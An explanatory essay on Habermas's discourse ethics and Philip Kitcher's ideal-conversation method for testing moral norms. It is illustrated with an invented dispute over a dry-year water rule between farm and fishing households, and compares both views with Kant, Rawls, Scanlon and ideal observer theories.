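# Ideal conversation among all affected parties as a test of moral correctness

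## What does it mean to test a moral norm by a conversation?

A moral norm is a general rule about how people may, must or must not act, such as "keep your promises" or "do not own another person". People disagree about which norms are correct, and philosophers also disagree about what it means for a norm to be correct. One answer is that a moral norm is correct if everyone it affects would accept it in a well-conducted conversation.

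Two philosophers have developed this answer most fully. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, called his version discourse ethics. In *Morality and Ethical Life*, Habermas (1988) presented it as a new form of Immanuel Kant's ethics, based on communication between people instead of the reasoning of a single mind. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, treats ethics in *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012) as something humans have worked out together over tens of thousands of years, at first in small bands. He proposes the ideal conversation as a way to continue that work among billions of people.

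### Who talks, how they talk, and what counts as acceptance

Both philosophers would include a wide range of people in the conversation. Habermas includes everyone whose interests a norm or its side effects would affect. In the *Précis*, Kitcher includes all human beings, even those not yet born. *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Justice Everywhere's account of an interview about his later lectures, describes a conversation that includes the perspective of everyone a moral problem affects. The motive for including so many people is historical. Kitcher points out that the eighteenth-century argument over slavery excluded the slaves, and that a norm permitting slavery will be accepted more easily among slave owners than it would be if the slaves took part.

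The conditions of the conversation matter because people accept norms for bad reasons, such as fear, ignorance of the consequences, or wanting the conversation to end. Habermas's conditions are mostly rules of fair argument: anyone may speak, anyone may question anything, and only better reasons may sway the participants. Kitcher also requires participants to have the facts right and to adjust their own wants in response to the wants of others, a condition he calls mutual engagement.

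Everyone has to accept the norm, so a majority vote is not enough. A bargain is not enough either. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, insists that each participant agree because the reasons convince her, not because the deal is the best she can get for herself. Kitcher also hopes for consensus, but he allows an answer that people find acceptable even if they do not think it is the best.

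### The river valley

In an invented example, 40 farm households in a river valley draw water to irrigate their crops, and 200 fishing households downstream live off the river. Valley residents are considering a norm, the dry-year rule, that would let the farm households draw more water than usual when the rains fail. The rule would save crops but leave less water in the lower river, so the fishing households would lose part of their catch. Seasonal workers, who live elsewhere for most of the year, depend on the farms' harvest for their wages. People not yet born will inherit the river in whatever state the dry years leave it. The rule would also affect the fish and other animals.

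The 40 farm households could meet and approve the dry-year rule, but their approval would show very little about whether the rule is right. If the 200 fishing households came too, they could vote the rule down even if the farms were about to fail and the loss of fish were slight, so that vote would not show much either. Requiring everyone to accept a rule protects each group from being overruled by the other.

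The conditions can fail to hold even when both groups are present. Many of the fishing families might owe the farmers money and keep quiet, or nobody might have measured how far the catch would fall. The farmers might also threaten to build a dam if they do not get their way. If the fishing families signed because of this threat, Habermas would not count their agreement. Even a frank and well-informed meeting of all 240 households would leave out the workers, the unborn and the animals, whose interests the rule also affects.

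### Other ways to test the rule

Many people think a moral question is more like a question of fact. On this view, which philosophers call moral realism, there is a truth about whether the dry-year rule is right, and it does not depend on what anyone thinks. Everyone in the valley could discuss the rule under perfect conditions, agree, and still be wrong. In the matching picture of moral progress, people discover truths that do not depend on any mind. Kitcher calls this the "Discovery View" and rejects it.

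Kitcher's evidence is historical. John Woolman, a Quaker who became an early campaigner against slavery in the American colonies, felt uneasy when his employer told him to draw up a contract for the sale of a slave. He drew it up anyway, and became confident that slavery was wrong only after long discussion with fellow Quakers and with defenders of slavery. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays when he saw fluorescence on a screen, but Kitcher can find no comparable observation in Woolman's story. This is decent evidence about how people come to hold moral views, but weaker evidence about what makes those views correct. Mathematicians also persuade one another by argument, and many of them still think that they discover theorems.

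Habermas has a different reason for giving up moral facts. A factual statement describes how things are, whereas a moral statement prescribes what people should do. He thinks that without a divinely ordered world, or some substitute for it, there is nothing for a moral statement to match.

A farmer might also test the rule alone, using Kant's classic universal-law test: act only on a maxim, meaning a personal policy, that you can at the same time will as a law for everyone. Her maxim is roughly "in a drought, whoever is upstream may take more", and she asks whether she could will that everyone act on it, including those upstream of her. Habermas objects that Kant tacitly assumed each person could imagine being in everyone else's situation, which holds only where people live in much the same way and want much the same things. A farmer who imagines being in a fishing family may think mainly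 about the lost income, while the family might care more about whether the children can stay on the river. So Habermas has the group carry out the test together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* quotes a formulation by the philosopher Thomas McCarthy, which Habermas adopted, that shifts the emphasis from what each person can will without contradiction to what all can will in agreement.

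The ideal observer test also relies on one person's judgment. Philosophers in this tradition, who often trace it to David Hume and Adam Smith, imagine an observer who has full information about the case and, on most accounts, no stake in it. Many of them make the observer omniscient. On this view, an action is right if the observer would approve of it. The observer would know exactly what each fishing household loses under the dry-year rule without hearing from any of them.

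John Rawls, the American political philosopher, replaced the single judge with an agreement. In his original position, free and equal people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them their class, their talents, their religion and everything else that would let them favour their own case. Someone behind the veil would not know whether she farmed or fished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* stresses that Rawls designed it for the basic institutions of a society, such as its constitution and its system of property, so it would apply to a water rule only indirectly. It is also a thought experiment, and because the veil removes whatever would make the parties argue differently, one reader can work out alone what all of them would choose. Habermas thinks the veil is unnecessary. His participants know who they are, and the fairness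 has to come from how they argue.

The closest relative of the conversational test is the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. People know their own circumstances rather than reasoning behind a veil, and they take account of others because they want to be able to justify themselves to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, each individual's objection is compared with each other individual's, and many small complaints do not add up to outweigh a large one. Suppose a farm family would lose its farm without the extra water, while each fishing family would lose a tenth of a season's catch with it. A fishing family that saw this would have to withdraw its objection if every alternative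 put a heavier burden on someone else, even though there are 200 such families.

Some readers will find this a strength and others absurd. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists the treatment of groups of different sizes among the points on which critics find Scanlon's view implausible, along with its treatment of animals and of people with limited cognitive abilities. In the valley example, Scanlon differs from Habermas in asking whether a fishing family *could* reasonably reject the rule. The answer depends on the strength of the family's reasons, so a thoughtful outsider might reach it without asking the family whether it does reject the rule.

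### Making a norm correct and showing that it is

A vote for mayor is constitutive, meaning that it creates the fact it settles, since there was no fact about who the new mayor was before the vote. When a thermometer shows that a child has a fever, the reading is evidential, because the child would have had the fever even if nobody had checked.

A thermometer can be wrong, and a doctor who distrusts it can use another one or feel the child's forehead. An honest vote may choose a bad mayor, but it can't be mistaken about who the mayor is, because the vote decides that. Nothing else can replace the vote either. Even if a pollster predicted the result exactly, her prediction wouldn't put anyone in office.

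The claim that a norm is correct if everyone affected would accept it can be read in two ways. On a constitutive reading, the norm is correct because the conversation endorses it. On an evidential reading, the norm is correct on some other ground, and the endorsement is a sign of that, perhaps a very good one. Ideal observer theories are a clear example of the constitutive kind, with an observer's approval in place of the conversation's endorsement. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) explains that, on these theories, an action is right because the observer would approve of it, and not because the observer detects that it is already right. The same paper gives discussion between people an evidential role. Someone with a hidden prejudice may not notice it until others point it out, so discussion can bring her judgement closer to that of the observer, whose approval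 still determines what is right.

Habermas leans towards the constitutive side, at least for morality. He writes that agreement among people who argue well merely points to the truth of a factual claim, but "makes a constructive contribution" to the validity of a moral norm, though that contribution may be only part of what makes the norm valid. Kitcher's position is also open to dispute. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) uses him as a test case for whether a good moral method only helps to bring about progress or is itself part of what progress is.

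### Correctness and legitimacy

Suppose the valley's elected council holds a hearing, follows its own procedures and adopts the dry-year rule by one vote. The decision may well be legitimate, meaning that it has the standing to bind people in the valley, including those who argued against it, but the rule may still be morally wrong.

Now suppose there is no council decision. A water engineer who holds no public office correctly works out by herself which rule everyone would accept, and locks the sluice gates to enforce it. The rule is correct if the conversational test is sound, but she still had no right to impose it.

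Philosophers disagree about how far the two can separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts Rawls, for whom institutions can be legitimate and unjust but never just and illegitimate, with Philip Pettit, who allows both combinations because he separates the quality of a social order from the way a state imposes it. Both are discussing the justice of states, which is narrower than moral correctness, but the engineer's case makes Pettit's view attractive for the valley too. The word "legitimate" also has a purely descriptive use, going back to the sociologist Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate if people believe it has the right to rule, so a council could be legitimate in this sense without having that right.

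In practice, the council might therefore owe the fishing households a hearing even if nothing they said could change whether the dry-year rule is correct. The hearing would then bear on the council's right to decide.

### A conversation that never takes place

The conversation discussed so far has been hypothetical. Kitcher grants that nobody could hold the conversation he describes, because any attempt would be a cacophony and many of its members have not been born. He still wants living people to use the method, and in the Justice Everywhere interview he called the French Citizens' Convention on Climate a good start. Habermas also intends his test for real participants in real arguments, but he lets them represent absent people by imagining their point of view.

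The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related objection to Rawls, that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. Even if a family would have sold its boat for a fair price, a neighbour may not take the boat and leave the money. Defenders of Rawls's original position reply that it is meant to help people see what their own convictions already commit them to, not to create new obligations, and that an imagined agreement can do this as well as a real one.

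The reply works less well for the river valley. The fishing households were brought in because the farmers could examine their own convictions with great care and still miss what a fishing family would tell them. But the test, as it stands, depends only on what everyone would accept under ideal conditions, and someone with enough knowledge and imagination might work that out without consulting the fishing families. This leaves open whether the test requires anyone to speak.

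## How does Kitcher's conversation under mutual engagement work?

Since Kitcher rejects the Discovery View, he cannot settle a moral dispute by looking for the facts of the matter. He also denies that there are moral experts whose word others should take. So people have to work out an answer together. Kitcher uses Woolman to show how little one person can settle alone. Woolman knew that his neighbours dealt in slaves without qualms, and he could not tell from his own unease whether he was right or merely squeamish. A formal test such as Kant's would not have helped much, because he would have had good reason to wonder whether it was the right test and whether he had applied it properly.

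Kitcher's denial that ethics has experts applies only to some questions. He calls ethics a social technology, which he thinks people invented to deal with altruism failures, his term for occasions when someone ignores what others plainly want. He thinks people later also used it to widen what they could do with their lives. The philosopher Zed Adams asked why a technology should have no experts. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012), Kitcher granted that it has some. If a leaking sluice in the river valley wastes water that neither the farms nor the fish get, anyone who knows how to mend it can solve the problem. The dry-year rule is harder because it helps some households and harms others, so somebody has to decide how much each loss matters. Kitcher says individuals can only make proposals about that, and the community has to choose.

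A philosopher may know more history than the farmers, draw finer distinctions and even be better at empathy. Kitcher welcomes all of this as help with the conversation, but he denies that it gives her the authority to decide for everyone else. A moral realist could agree and still insist that some people are better judges of moral questions. Kitcher can reject this claim only because he has already denied that there is an independent moral truth to judge, so his case against experts is no stronger than his case against moral facts.

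### The campfire

Kitcher models his method on the moral discussions of small hunter-gatherer bands, which he wants to recover. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, adults meet on roughly equal terms in the "cool hour" of the day to discuss the rules they live by. He estimates that people practised ethics this way for about the first 80 per cent of its history, before larger societies brought hierarchy and religious authority.

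The history is open to doubt. The philosopher Allen Buchanan suspects that women were not equals in these early societies. Thomas (2014), in *Beyond the Hall of Mirrors*, points out that many Native American societies at the time of European contact were highly stratified and kept some adults out of rule-making altogether. Kitcher stands by his anthropological sources, especially Richard Lee's work on the !Kung. Thomas thinks the central claim, that rules arose to remedy altruism failures, holds even if these doubts are right. It probably does, but the case for including everyone would be weaker, since a band can also keep the peace with rules that only a few members make. Kitcher's better reason for inclusion is that people's actions now affect strangers all over the world, so a remedy limited to the band would leave most altruism failures untouched.

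### From facts to balancing

Kitcher set out the first full version of the method in *The Ethical Project* (2011) and summarised it in the *Précis* a year later. Suppose, for example, that the farm households begin by asking for 30 per cent more water than usual in a dry year, and the fishing households want them to take no extra.

The participants must first get the facts right about the natural world, about what an action would do to other people, and about what other people want. In the valley, a survey might find that 20 per cent is enough to save the crops and that the catch drops steeply once the extra passes 15 per cent. The farmers might also learn that the fishing families can bear a lean year and mainly fear that their children will have to leave the river.

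Kitcher adds that participants must understand how everyone's preferences would change if a discussion made each person's wants plain to all. It is odd to list this among the facts, because it is a result of the discussion itself. The 240 households could find it out by meeting, but nobody can hold a conversation among all human beings, so someone would have to guess how their preferences would change.

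The requirement of factual accuracy also rules out appeals to religious authority, because Kitcher counts the belief that a transcendent being prescribes what people should do as an error about the natural world. A fishing family that believes God gave the river to its ancestors could speak of its attachment to the river, but could not offer that belief as a reason. Kitcher expects that dropping such claims would make many of today's angriest disputes easier to resolve. That may be true, but he also observes that most people who have ever lived took their ethics from such a source. Believers will want to know why they should care what they would accept if they lost their faith.

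Next the participants filter their desires, discarding any that conflict with parts of ethical practice they already agree on. If one farmer wants the extra water partly to bankrupt a rival downstream, they discard that wish. This step is more questionable when the agreed practice is itself part of the problem. Suppose everyone in the valley has always accepted that upstream users come first. The fishing families' wish for a guaranteed flow conflicts with that custom, so a strict filter would remove it before anyone had discussed it.

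Kitcher calls the step after the filter primitive mirroring. Each participant sees that others have particular wants and changes her own preferences to give theirs some priority. The farmers, who now know that 20 per cent would do, might come down to 17, and the fishing families might come up to 10. In Kitcher's account, they move because learning about others has changed what they want, whereas bargainers give way to get something back.

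Buchanan asked whether being responsive to others meant giving their desires the same weight as one's own or only some weight. Kitcher answered that these are only two of many possibilities. Altruism varies in how strongly a person responds, to whom, and in which situations, and he refuses to fix the right amount in advance. This keeps the method flexible, but a farmer who came down by a single percentage point could fairly say that he had given the fishing families "some priority".

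The valley is still stuck between 10 and 17. In extended mirroring, participants look beyond the two conflicting wants to how other people react to the conflict, then to how people assess those reactions, and so on with no fixed limit. A fishing family might consider that the seasonal workers side with the farms, that other fishing families put this down to the workers' wages, and that the workers find this explanation insulting. If each of the 240 households reacted separately to the wants of every other household, there would be 57,360 reactions. If each household then assessed every reaction except its own, that would add about 13.7 million assessments, not counting those of the workers or anyone unborn. Real people would have to group similar reactions and stop early.

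To reach a judgement from all these assessments, a participant needs a way of weighing them, which Kitcher calls a scheme of balancing. The original disagreement can return here, because households may use different schemes. One might give most weight to whoever stands to lose most, which favours the farms, while another gives most weight to the most widely shared reactions, which favours the river. They could agree on every fact and every reaction and still end up at 17 and 10 per cent. Kitcher then asks them to state their schemes openly and discuss how each one responds to everyone's predicament. They might settle on 14 per cent, with the farms paying into a fund for lean fishing seasons. All the households must find this rule acceptable, but few of them need to think it the best possible one.

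Kitcher has no master rule for choosing between schemes, but he offers an ideal of the good in which everyone has a serious and equal opportunity for a worthwhile life. He wants the ideal and the method to support each other, so a conversation run by the method should endorse the ideal, and the method should fit it. This test of coherence counts against a scheme that ignores the fishing families. It helps much less in choosing between two schemes that both take everyone into account, which are the schemes decent people are likely to disagree about. Kitcher calls the whole proposal a "first crude effort".

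When conversation fails, Kitcher allows willing groups to try out an answer and see how they live with it. He also asks groups that disagree because the facts are unsettled to tolerate one another under certain conditions. Trials suit practices that a group can keep to itself, such as how to run a school or a household. They suit the river less well, because the farms' trial of the dry-year rule would also affect the fishing families, whether or not they volunteered.

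Thomas thinks this method is too introspective. He traces mirroring to Adam Smith, who thought that people learn to judge themselves by seeing how others react to them, as if in mirrors, and then build an imaginary "impartial spectator" from the reflections. But every mirror distorts, and people cannot correct for biases they have not noticed. Kitcher borrows a remedy from the American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952), who saw a clash between reflections as a chance to improve the mirrors. Thomas replies that Dewey wanted people to go beyond examining reflections and change their habits and surroundings. In the valley, that might mean digging a reservoir to store water in wet years, which would leave much less to argue about. A participant could still propose a reservoir, so the objection is not fatal, but a procedure whose steps are mostly about adjusting wants could easily lead people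 to treat the available choices as fixed.

### Reasons go missing

Buchanan noticed a larger gap. The people in Kitcher's conversation know the facts, tell one another what they want and adjust to one another, but they do not seem to argue. A farmer can say how much he wants the water, and his neighbours can mirror that want, without anyone asking him to justify it. Suppose the valley already makes its mills release water in a drought. A fishing family would ask why farms should be different. The farmer would then owe them an answer, and "people can wait for flour, but a dead orchard takes ten years to replace" might persuade someone his distress alone had not moved.

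In a 2012 reply, Kitcher agreed that his discussants "are not shown as reasoning with one another", and that as people built up a body of rules, they must have begun to ask how new proposals fitted with the old ones. He attributed the omission to his eagerness to present ethics as a social practice and to keep theory at a distance. He said the remedy was to add conditions on when participants must try to justify a proposal and on what a justification should and should not contain. He thought these conditions would strengthen the method, but he did not write them in the reply.

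### Democratic contractualism

Kitcher returned to the method in his 2019 Munich lectures, published in 2021 as *Moral Progress*. He calls the new version democratic contractualism and states it in eleven principles, all listed in Kellogg's review, *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* (2022).

An inquiry now begins with a complaint. A situation is problematic at first appearance (prima facie) if some person or group resents that the accepted moral framework permits it. The farm families, for example, might resent a framework that lets an orchard die while water runs past it. Their resentment entitles them to a hearing, though it does not prove them right.

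A society cannot look into every complaint at once, so it has to decide which are urgent. A complaint is urgent if representatives of the group's different perspectives would rank it among the urgent ones in an inclusive, well-informed deliberation that starts from sympathy with those who complain. Suppose the seasonal workers also complain about the sheds they sleep in. Kitcher counts the valley's choice of topic as unjustified if everyone in the deliberation would rank a complaint it passed over above one it took up. This safeguard is weak, because if a single participant ranked the water above the sheds, the valley could justifiably leave the workers waiting. Kitcher would answer that the participants are sympathetic and well informed, so a landlord protecting his rents would not count. But then the valley needs something close to an ideal conversation just to decide which complaint to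 discuss first.

The inquiry is an ideal conversation, and Kitcher sets three conditions for it. The perspectives of everyone with something at stake in the situation, whom he calls stakeholders, must be "represented". Participants may consider a proposal only if it and its supporting judgements are consistent with the best information available. The participants must also be mutually engaged. They may conclude that the situation is not problematic after all, in which case the complaint fails. Otherwise, they look for a way to resolve the situation.

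A proposal is a justified resolution if an ideal conversation would endorse the move from the old situation to the new one. Kitcher requires that conversation to cover the stakeholders in both situations. A town at the mouth of the river might not object to present practice, but its wells could turn salty if the farms drew more water. The conversation therefore has to take account of the town's perspective.

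Even a justified resolution might turn out to be a mistake. For Kitcher, a change is progressive only if it "would be retained in an indefinitely proceeding sequence of justified resolutions". If the valley adopts the 14 per cent rule and a later, properly conducted inquiry leads it to drop the rule, then adopting it was not progress, however good the first conversation was. Nobody can inspect an indefinite sequence, so any claim of progress remains provisional.

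The verdict also depends on how one describes the change. In the *Précis*, Kitcher gives the example of an ancient law that punished a murderer by killing one of his relatives. Executing the murderer instead looked like progress, though Kitcher adds that this change need not be final. A later society that abolishes the death penalty can still keep the principle that the punishment should fall on the culprit. Likewise, the valley might later cut the 14 per cent to 11 while keeping the principle that the farms and the river share the shortage. The change would then fail the test if described as setting a percentage, but would so far have passed if described as adopting a principle of sharing. Kitcher's formula does not specify which description to use.

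The conversation has a bigger role in this version than in Kitcher's 2011 book. There, progress meant performing the functions of ethics better, and people needed the conversation mainly where those functions conflicted. By 2021 he defined progress by what ideal conversations would endorse and keep, so *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* can read him as holding that the right procedure is all there is to progress. But he also kept the older idea. Testini's review of *Moral Progress* (2024) points out that the book still describes morality as a device for making people more responsive to one another, and progress as improving that device. It is unclear which account Kitcher would follow if an ideal conversation kept endorsing a change that made people less responsive.

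Kitcher only partly answered Buchanan's criticism. His principles now mention the judgements that participants offer in support of a proposal, which gives reasons a recognised place. But the general requirement on those judgements is that they fit the available information. The farmer's remark about orchards meets this requirement if orchards do take ten years to replace. The participants must then decide, with little guidance, whether that is a good enough reason to treat farms differently from mills.

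Testini raises a different objection, that a procedure built on sympathy and mutual respect seems to assume that everyone has an equal right to take part. This is already a moral judgement, and Kitcher seems to have to accept it as true before any conversation begins. He could reply that he offers the procedure only as a proposal, which the conversation may revise. This reply works if the people revising it already include everyone. If slave owners met alone and decided that slaves need not attend, Kitcher would want to say they were wrong, and he could not base that judgement on the outcome of their conversation.

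### Whose voice?

The 2021 principles require less than the *Précis*, which included every human being in the conversation. They require only that stakeholders' perspectives be represented, and someone else can do the representing. A retired fisherman who knew the river well, or an outsider who had studied the households carefully, might speak for all 200 of them. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* describes the condition as requiring that all potentially affected individuals "participate in the conversation", which is stronger than what Kitcher wrote.

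The weaker wording can accommodate the unborn, who cannot attend, but it requires someone to decide how many perspectives there are. The farmers might see the fishing families as a single group, while the families themselves see several, since some own boats, others rent them, and a few would be glad to sell up. If the families are absent, the others may not notice that one spokesman is not enough.

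Actual people have a more secure role at the start of the process, because an inquiry normally begins with somebody's resentment. In an abstract on his theory, Kitcher (2022) recommends "procedures for listening to voiced complaints", along with regular reviews to find oppressed people who do not protest because they have come to accept their condition. So somebody in the valley usually has to object before the process starts, but the principles would allow other people to take over from there.

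### A method for real people

Kitcher told Justice Everywhere that his method differs from the theories of Kant, Rawls and Habermas in that real people are meant to use it. He suggested that countries everywhere hold assemblies like the French climate convention and that the assemblies then talk to one another.

Some critics doubt that conversation has ever played the role Kitcher gives it. Kellogg quotes a commentator in *Moral Progress* who describes much of moral progress as a history of power, in which the dominated eventually seized some of it. Kellogg thinks people change their habits more through long conflicts than through talk. His example is assisted dying in the United States, where he credits the prosecution of Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who helped patients to die, with opening up a debate that had been stuck on whether such deaths were suicide or homicide. The example also supports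 a role for conversation, since the trial opened up a debate.

Kitcher partly agrees. He wrote in 2012 that past progress came largely from "fortunate power relations", when excluded people became too loud to ignore. He hopes that a method would make progress more regular and less dependent on luck. Because nobody was using the method, the history of the suffragettes cannot refute that hope or do much to support it. Testini adds that many people already know what would be right but lack the will to do it, and a better conversation may not give it to them.

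Kitcher's most recent book on the method, *The Rich and the Poor* (2025), applies it to global poverty, inequality and climate change. According to Berkey's review of the book, the conditions are much the same as before: the relevant perspectives are present in some form, only well-grounded information counts, and the parties try to understand one another and to reach conclusions that everyone can tolerate. Kitcher also objects in the book to mutualism, his term for the idea that a policy should benefit every cooperating party compared with the present. A mutualist would reject the dry-year rule if it left the fishing families slightly worse off, and would also reject a rule that took water from the farms to restore a ruined fishery. In Kitcher's conversation, people can accept such losses because they understand what others need.

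Kitcher expects individuals to estimate what an ideal deliberation would conclude, but he also wants representative samples of people to actually deliberate. His models are town meetings and the "minipublics" studied by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue in depth. Their conclusions might only inform elected officials. In the valley, a proportional panel of 24 households would have four farm households and twenty fishing households. That imbalance would be alarming if the panel voted, but it matters less if all 24 have to find the result tolerable. The panel would still have no seat for a seasonal worker unless someone thought to add one.

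Berkey finds the proposal promising for towns and countries but is less hopeful about the world as a whole. Existing minipublics have mostly brought together people from a single country, often from one community, who share many moral assumptions. Farmers in a poor country and taxpayers in a rich one may share fewer, and their interests conflict more sharply, so they may be less willing to compromise. Kitcher's evidence that mutual engagement can work does not help much here, because his examples in the *Précis* are loving families and close-knit communities that talk through hard problems, and their members already care what happens to one another.

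He nevertheless recommends the same approach for foreign aid. In The Inequality Podcast's *Philip Kitcher Transcript* (2026), he accepts the economist William Easterly's criticism that well-meant aid programmes have often done harm. He wants representatives of the donors and the recipient country to work out together which opportunities matter most as a first step, and to set up safeguards against making things worse. He recommends something similar when parents want a book removed from a school. He thinks the school should explain why the book matters, starting from what the parents believe, and be willing to agree that a particular child may not be ready for it, rather than give in or simply insist.

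Kitcher says he has been surprised by how much simple instructions improve such discussions. For instance, it helps if people say "I feel that productivity is important" instead of flatly asserting it. Softer language may keep a meeting in the valley civil, but a farmer may still want as much water as before. Kitcher looks to schools for the deeper change. He would have children make joint decisions from an early age, first on simple matters with classmates they know, and later on harder ones with people whose lives are very different from their own.

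## How does Habermas draw a test of norms from the rules of argument?

Buchanan complained that the people in Kitcher's conversation tell one another what they want without seeming to argue. Habermas starts from argument. He thinks anyone who seriously tries to convince someone else has already accepted certain rules, and he hopes to derive a test of moral norms from them.

Suppose an orchard owner in the river valley says to a woman who owns a fishing boat, "You ought to let us take more water this summer, because our trees are dying." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas's theory of language holds that the orchard owner is making three "validity claims" at once: that what he says is true, that his demand is right, and that he is sincere. The boat owner can challenge any of these, for example by answering that the trees look healthy, that growers have no right to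 ask, or that he really plans to sell the water to a bottling plant. By speaking, he has implicitly guaranteed that he could give her reasons if she asked.

Habermas's case for exactly three claims is weak. Andreas Dorschel pointed out that a listener can also reject a remark for being too loud. The philosopher Joseph Heath raises a more serious objection. Habermas holds that people understand an utterance when they know what would make it acceptable. He wants this to cover moral demands, so that speakers take on practical commitments simply by talking. But the boat owner understands "you ought to let us take more water" without knowing what could justify it. If Heath is right, ordinary talk commits people to little, and Habermas has to rely on what they commit themselves to when they argue.

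### Convincing people and getting one's way

Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which people coordinate what they do by reaching an understanding based on claims that each of them could defend, from strategic action, in which someone tries to influence others to get what he wants. The orchard owner acts communicatively if he wants the boat owner to see for herself that his demand is right, but strategically if he exaggerates the damage to his trees so that she will give in.

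The exaggeration works only if she believes he is being honest. Habermas generalises from cases like this and concludes that the strategic use of language is parasitic on the communicative use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think he fails to establish this, although Heath argues differently for a similar conclusion. An open threat to build a dam is an awkward case for Habermas because it works without pretence.

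The distinction is useful even if neither kind of action is more basic than the other. Karl-Otto Apel, who developed discourse ethics alongside Habermas, applies it to negotiation in an essay that Benhabib and Dallmayr (1990) included in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe thought that norms need no more justification than an agreement between the interested parties, such as a treaty on whale quotas. Apel replied that rival gangs can also reach that kind of agreement if both want to trade drugs undisturbed. Each gang will break the deal when it can do so safely, both use threats to get better terms, and the people who suffer from the trade have no say. In the valley, the farm and fishing households might settle their quarrel by agreeing to pay the seasonal workers less and sharing the savings. The deal would be at the workers' expense even if all 240 households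 were happy with it.

### The rules of discourse

If the boat owner rejects the orchard owner's demand, the two can bargain, exchange threats or drop the subject. They can also argue about whether the demand is right, each giving reasons meant to convince the other. Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for this kind of argument.

Some of its rules are simply logical, such as not contradicting oneself and treating like cases alike. Participants must also assert only what they believe, and either justify a claim when someone asks or explain why they will not. Habermas then needs rules to keep pressure and inequality out of the argument. He borrows these from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

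1. Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
2. Anyone may question any assertion.
3. Anyone may introduce any assertion.
4. Anyone may express attitudes, desires and needs.
5. No coercion, internal or external, may prevent a speaker from exercising these rights.

Habermas treats the list as a sample and never gives a complete one. The fourth rule allows people to express the kind of wants that Kitcher's participants exchange, but the second rule lets anyone ask why a want should count.

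Habermas looks for what he calls performative contradictions to show that people already accept these rules. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* defines one as a clash between what a speaker claims and something he must presuppose to make that claim validly. The standard example comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore: "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true at once, but a person who asserts that it is raining presents himself as believing it, which the second half denies.

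Suppose a farmer tells the fishing families, "I will prove to you that no fishing family's opinion about water is worth hearing." By offering them a proof, he treats their judgement as worth winning, but his claim denies that it is. He therefore contradicts the first rule while relying on it. The fifth rule works similarly. A farmer who says "we convinced them by threatening to call in their debts" misuses the word "convinced", because people who give in to a threat have not changed their minds about what is right.

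The method is less effective when the farmer is talking only to other farmers. If he tells them that nobody need listen to the fishing families, he treats everyone in the room as worth convincing, so he contradicts himself only if his claim is also addressed to people outside the room. Habermas thinks it is, because he holds that anyone who claims a statement is true takes on a duty to defend it against all future objections, whoever makes them, and he regards claims of rightness as analogous. The farmer would then have to answer the fishing families whether or not he had invited them. This is plausible if he says the rule is *right*, but if he says only that it suits the farms, he has made no moral claim and has no duty to give a moral argument.

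### (D) and (U)

Habermas states his test in two principles. The discourse principle, (D), connects the validity of a norm with the agreement of the people it affects. The universalization principle, (U), is more specific about what they have to agree to. He first presented (U) as a rule of argument comparable to the principle of induction, which lets scientists move from particular observations to a general law. (U) lets participants move from facts about how a norm would affect people to the conclusion that it is valid. He changed the wording of both over the years, and in substance they read as follows:

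| | 1983 | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| (D) | A norm can claim to be valid only if it meets, or could meet, with everyone's approval as participants in a practical discourse. | A norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discourse. |
| (U) | If a norm is valid, all affected can accept the effects its general observance is likely to have on everyone's interests, and they prefer these effects to those of the known alternatives. | A norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and value orientations. |

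In 1983, (D) was the principle of discourse ethics, and Habermas meant to prove (U) first and infer (D) from it. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy, he extended (D) to every kind of norm, including legal ones, and tried to argue from (D) to (U). This made (D) neutral between law and morality, so (U) had to supply whatever is distinctively moral. The philosopher Matthias Kettner thinks this change ended the original project of finding the moral point of view in the conditions of communication themselves.

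(U) also became stronger. The early version gives a necessary condition, so a norm could pass and still be invalid for some other reason. The later version makes passing sufficient as well, although readers of the English translation could miss this because it reads "A norm is valid when", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy amends to "if and only if". In a less noticed change, Habermas dropped the comparison with known alternatives, which is already missing from his 1988 wording. Without it, two incompatible rules might both pass. People in the valley could accept a 14 per cent limit with a fund for lean seasons, and also a 12 per cent limit without one, and the later (U) would count both as valid. Habermas could reply that people who know about a better rule will not accept a worse one, but then the comparison is still part of the test and would be better stated openly.

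### The dry-year rule, clause by clause

The households must first work out the *foreseeable effects* of *general observance*, meaning what would happen if every farm drew the extra water in every dry year, including several dry years in a row. That could be far worse for the fish than one farm doing so once. They must also count unintended side effects, such as salt in the wells of the town at the river's mouth, but only those that are foreseeable. If no competent person could have predicted the salt, the households did not misapply (U) by ignoring it, though they will have to reconsider the rule once the wells turn salty.

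Next, they consider the effects on *each person's interests and value orientations*. A gain to the farms cannot simply cancel a loss to one fishing family, because that family also has to be able to accept the result. Interests include income and health, while value orientations are people's deeper convictions about what matters in life. Habermas says he mentions value orientations so that the discussion does not marginalise a group's worldview. He is more generous here than Kitcher, since a fishing family that believes God gave the river to its ancestors may say so and explain what losing it would mean. The belief will not settle the matter for neighbours who do not share it, because Habermas wants participants to reach reasons that count for everyone.

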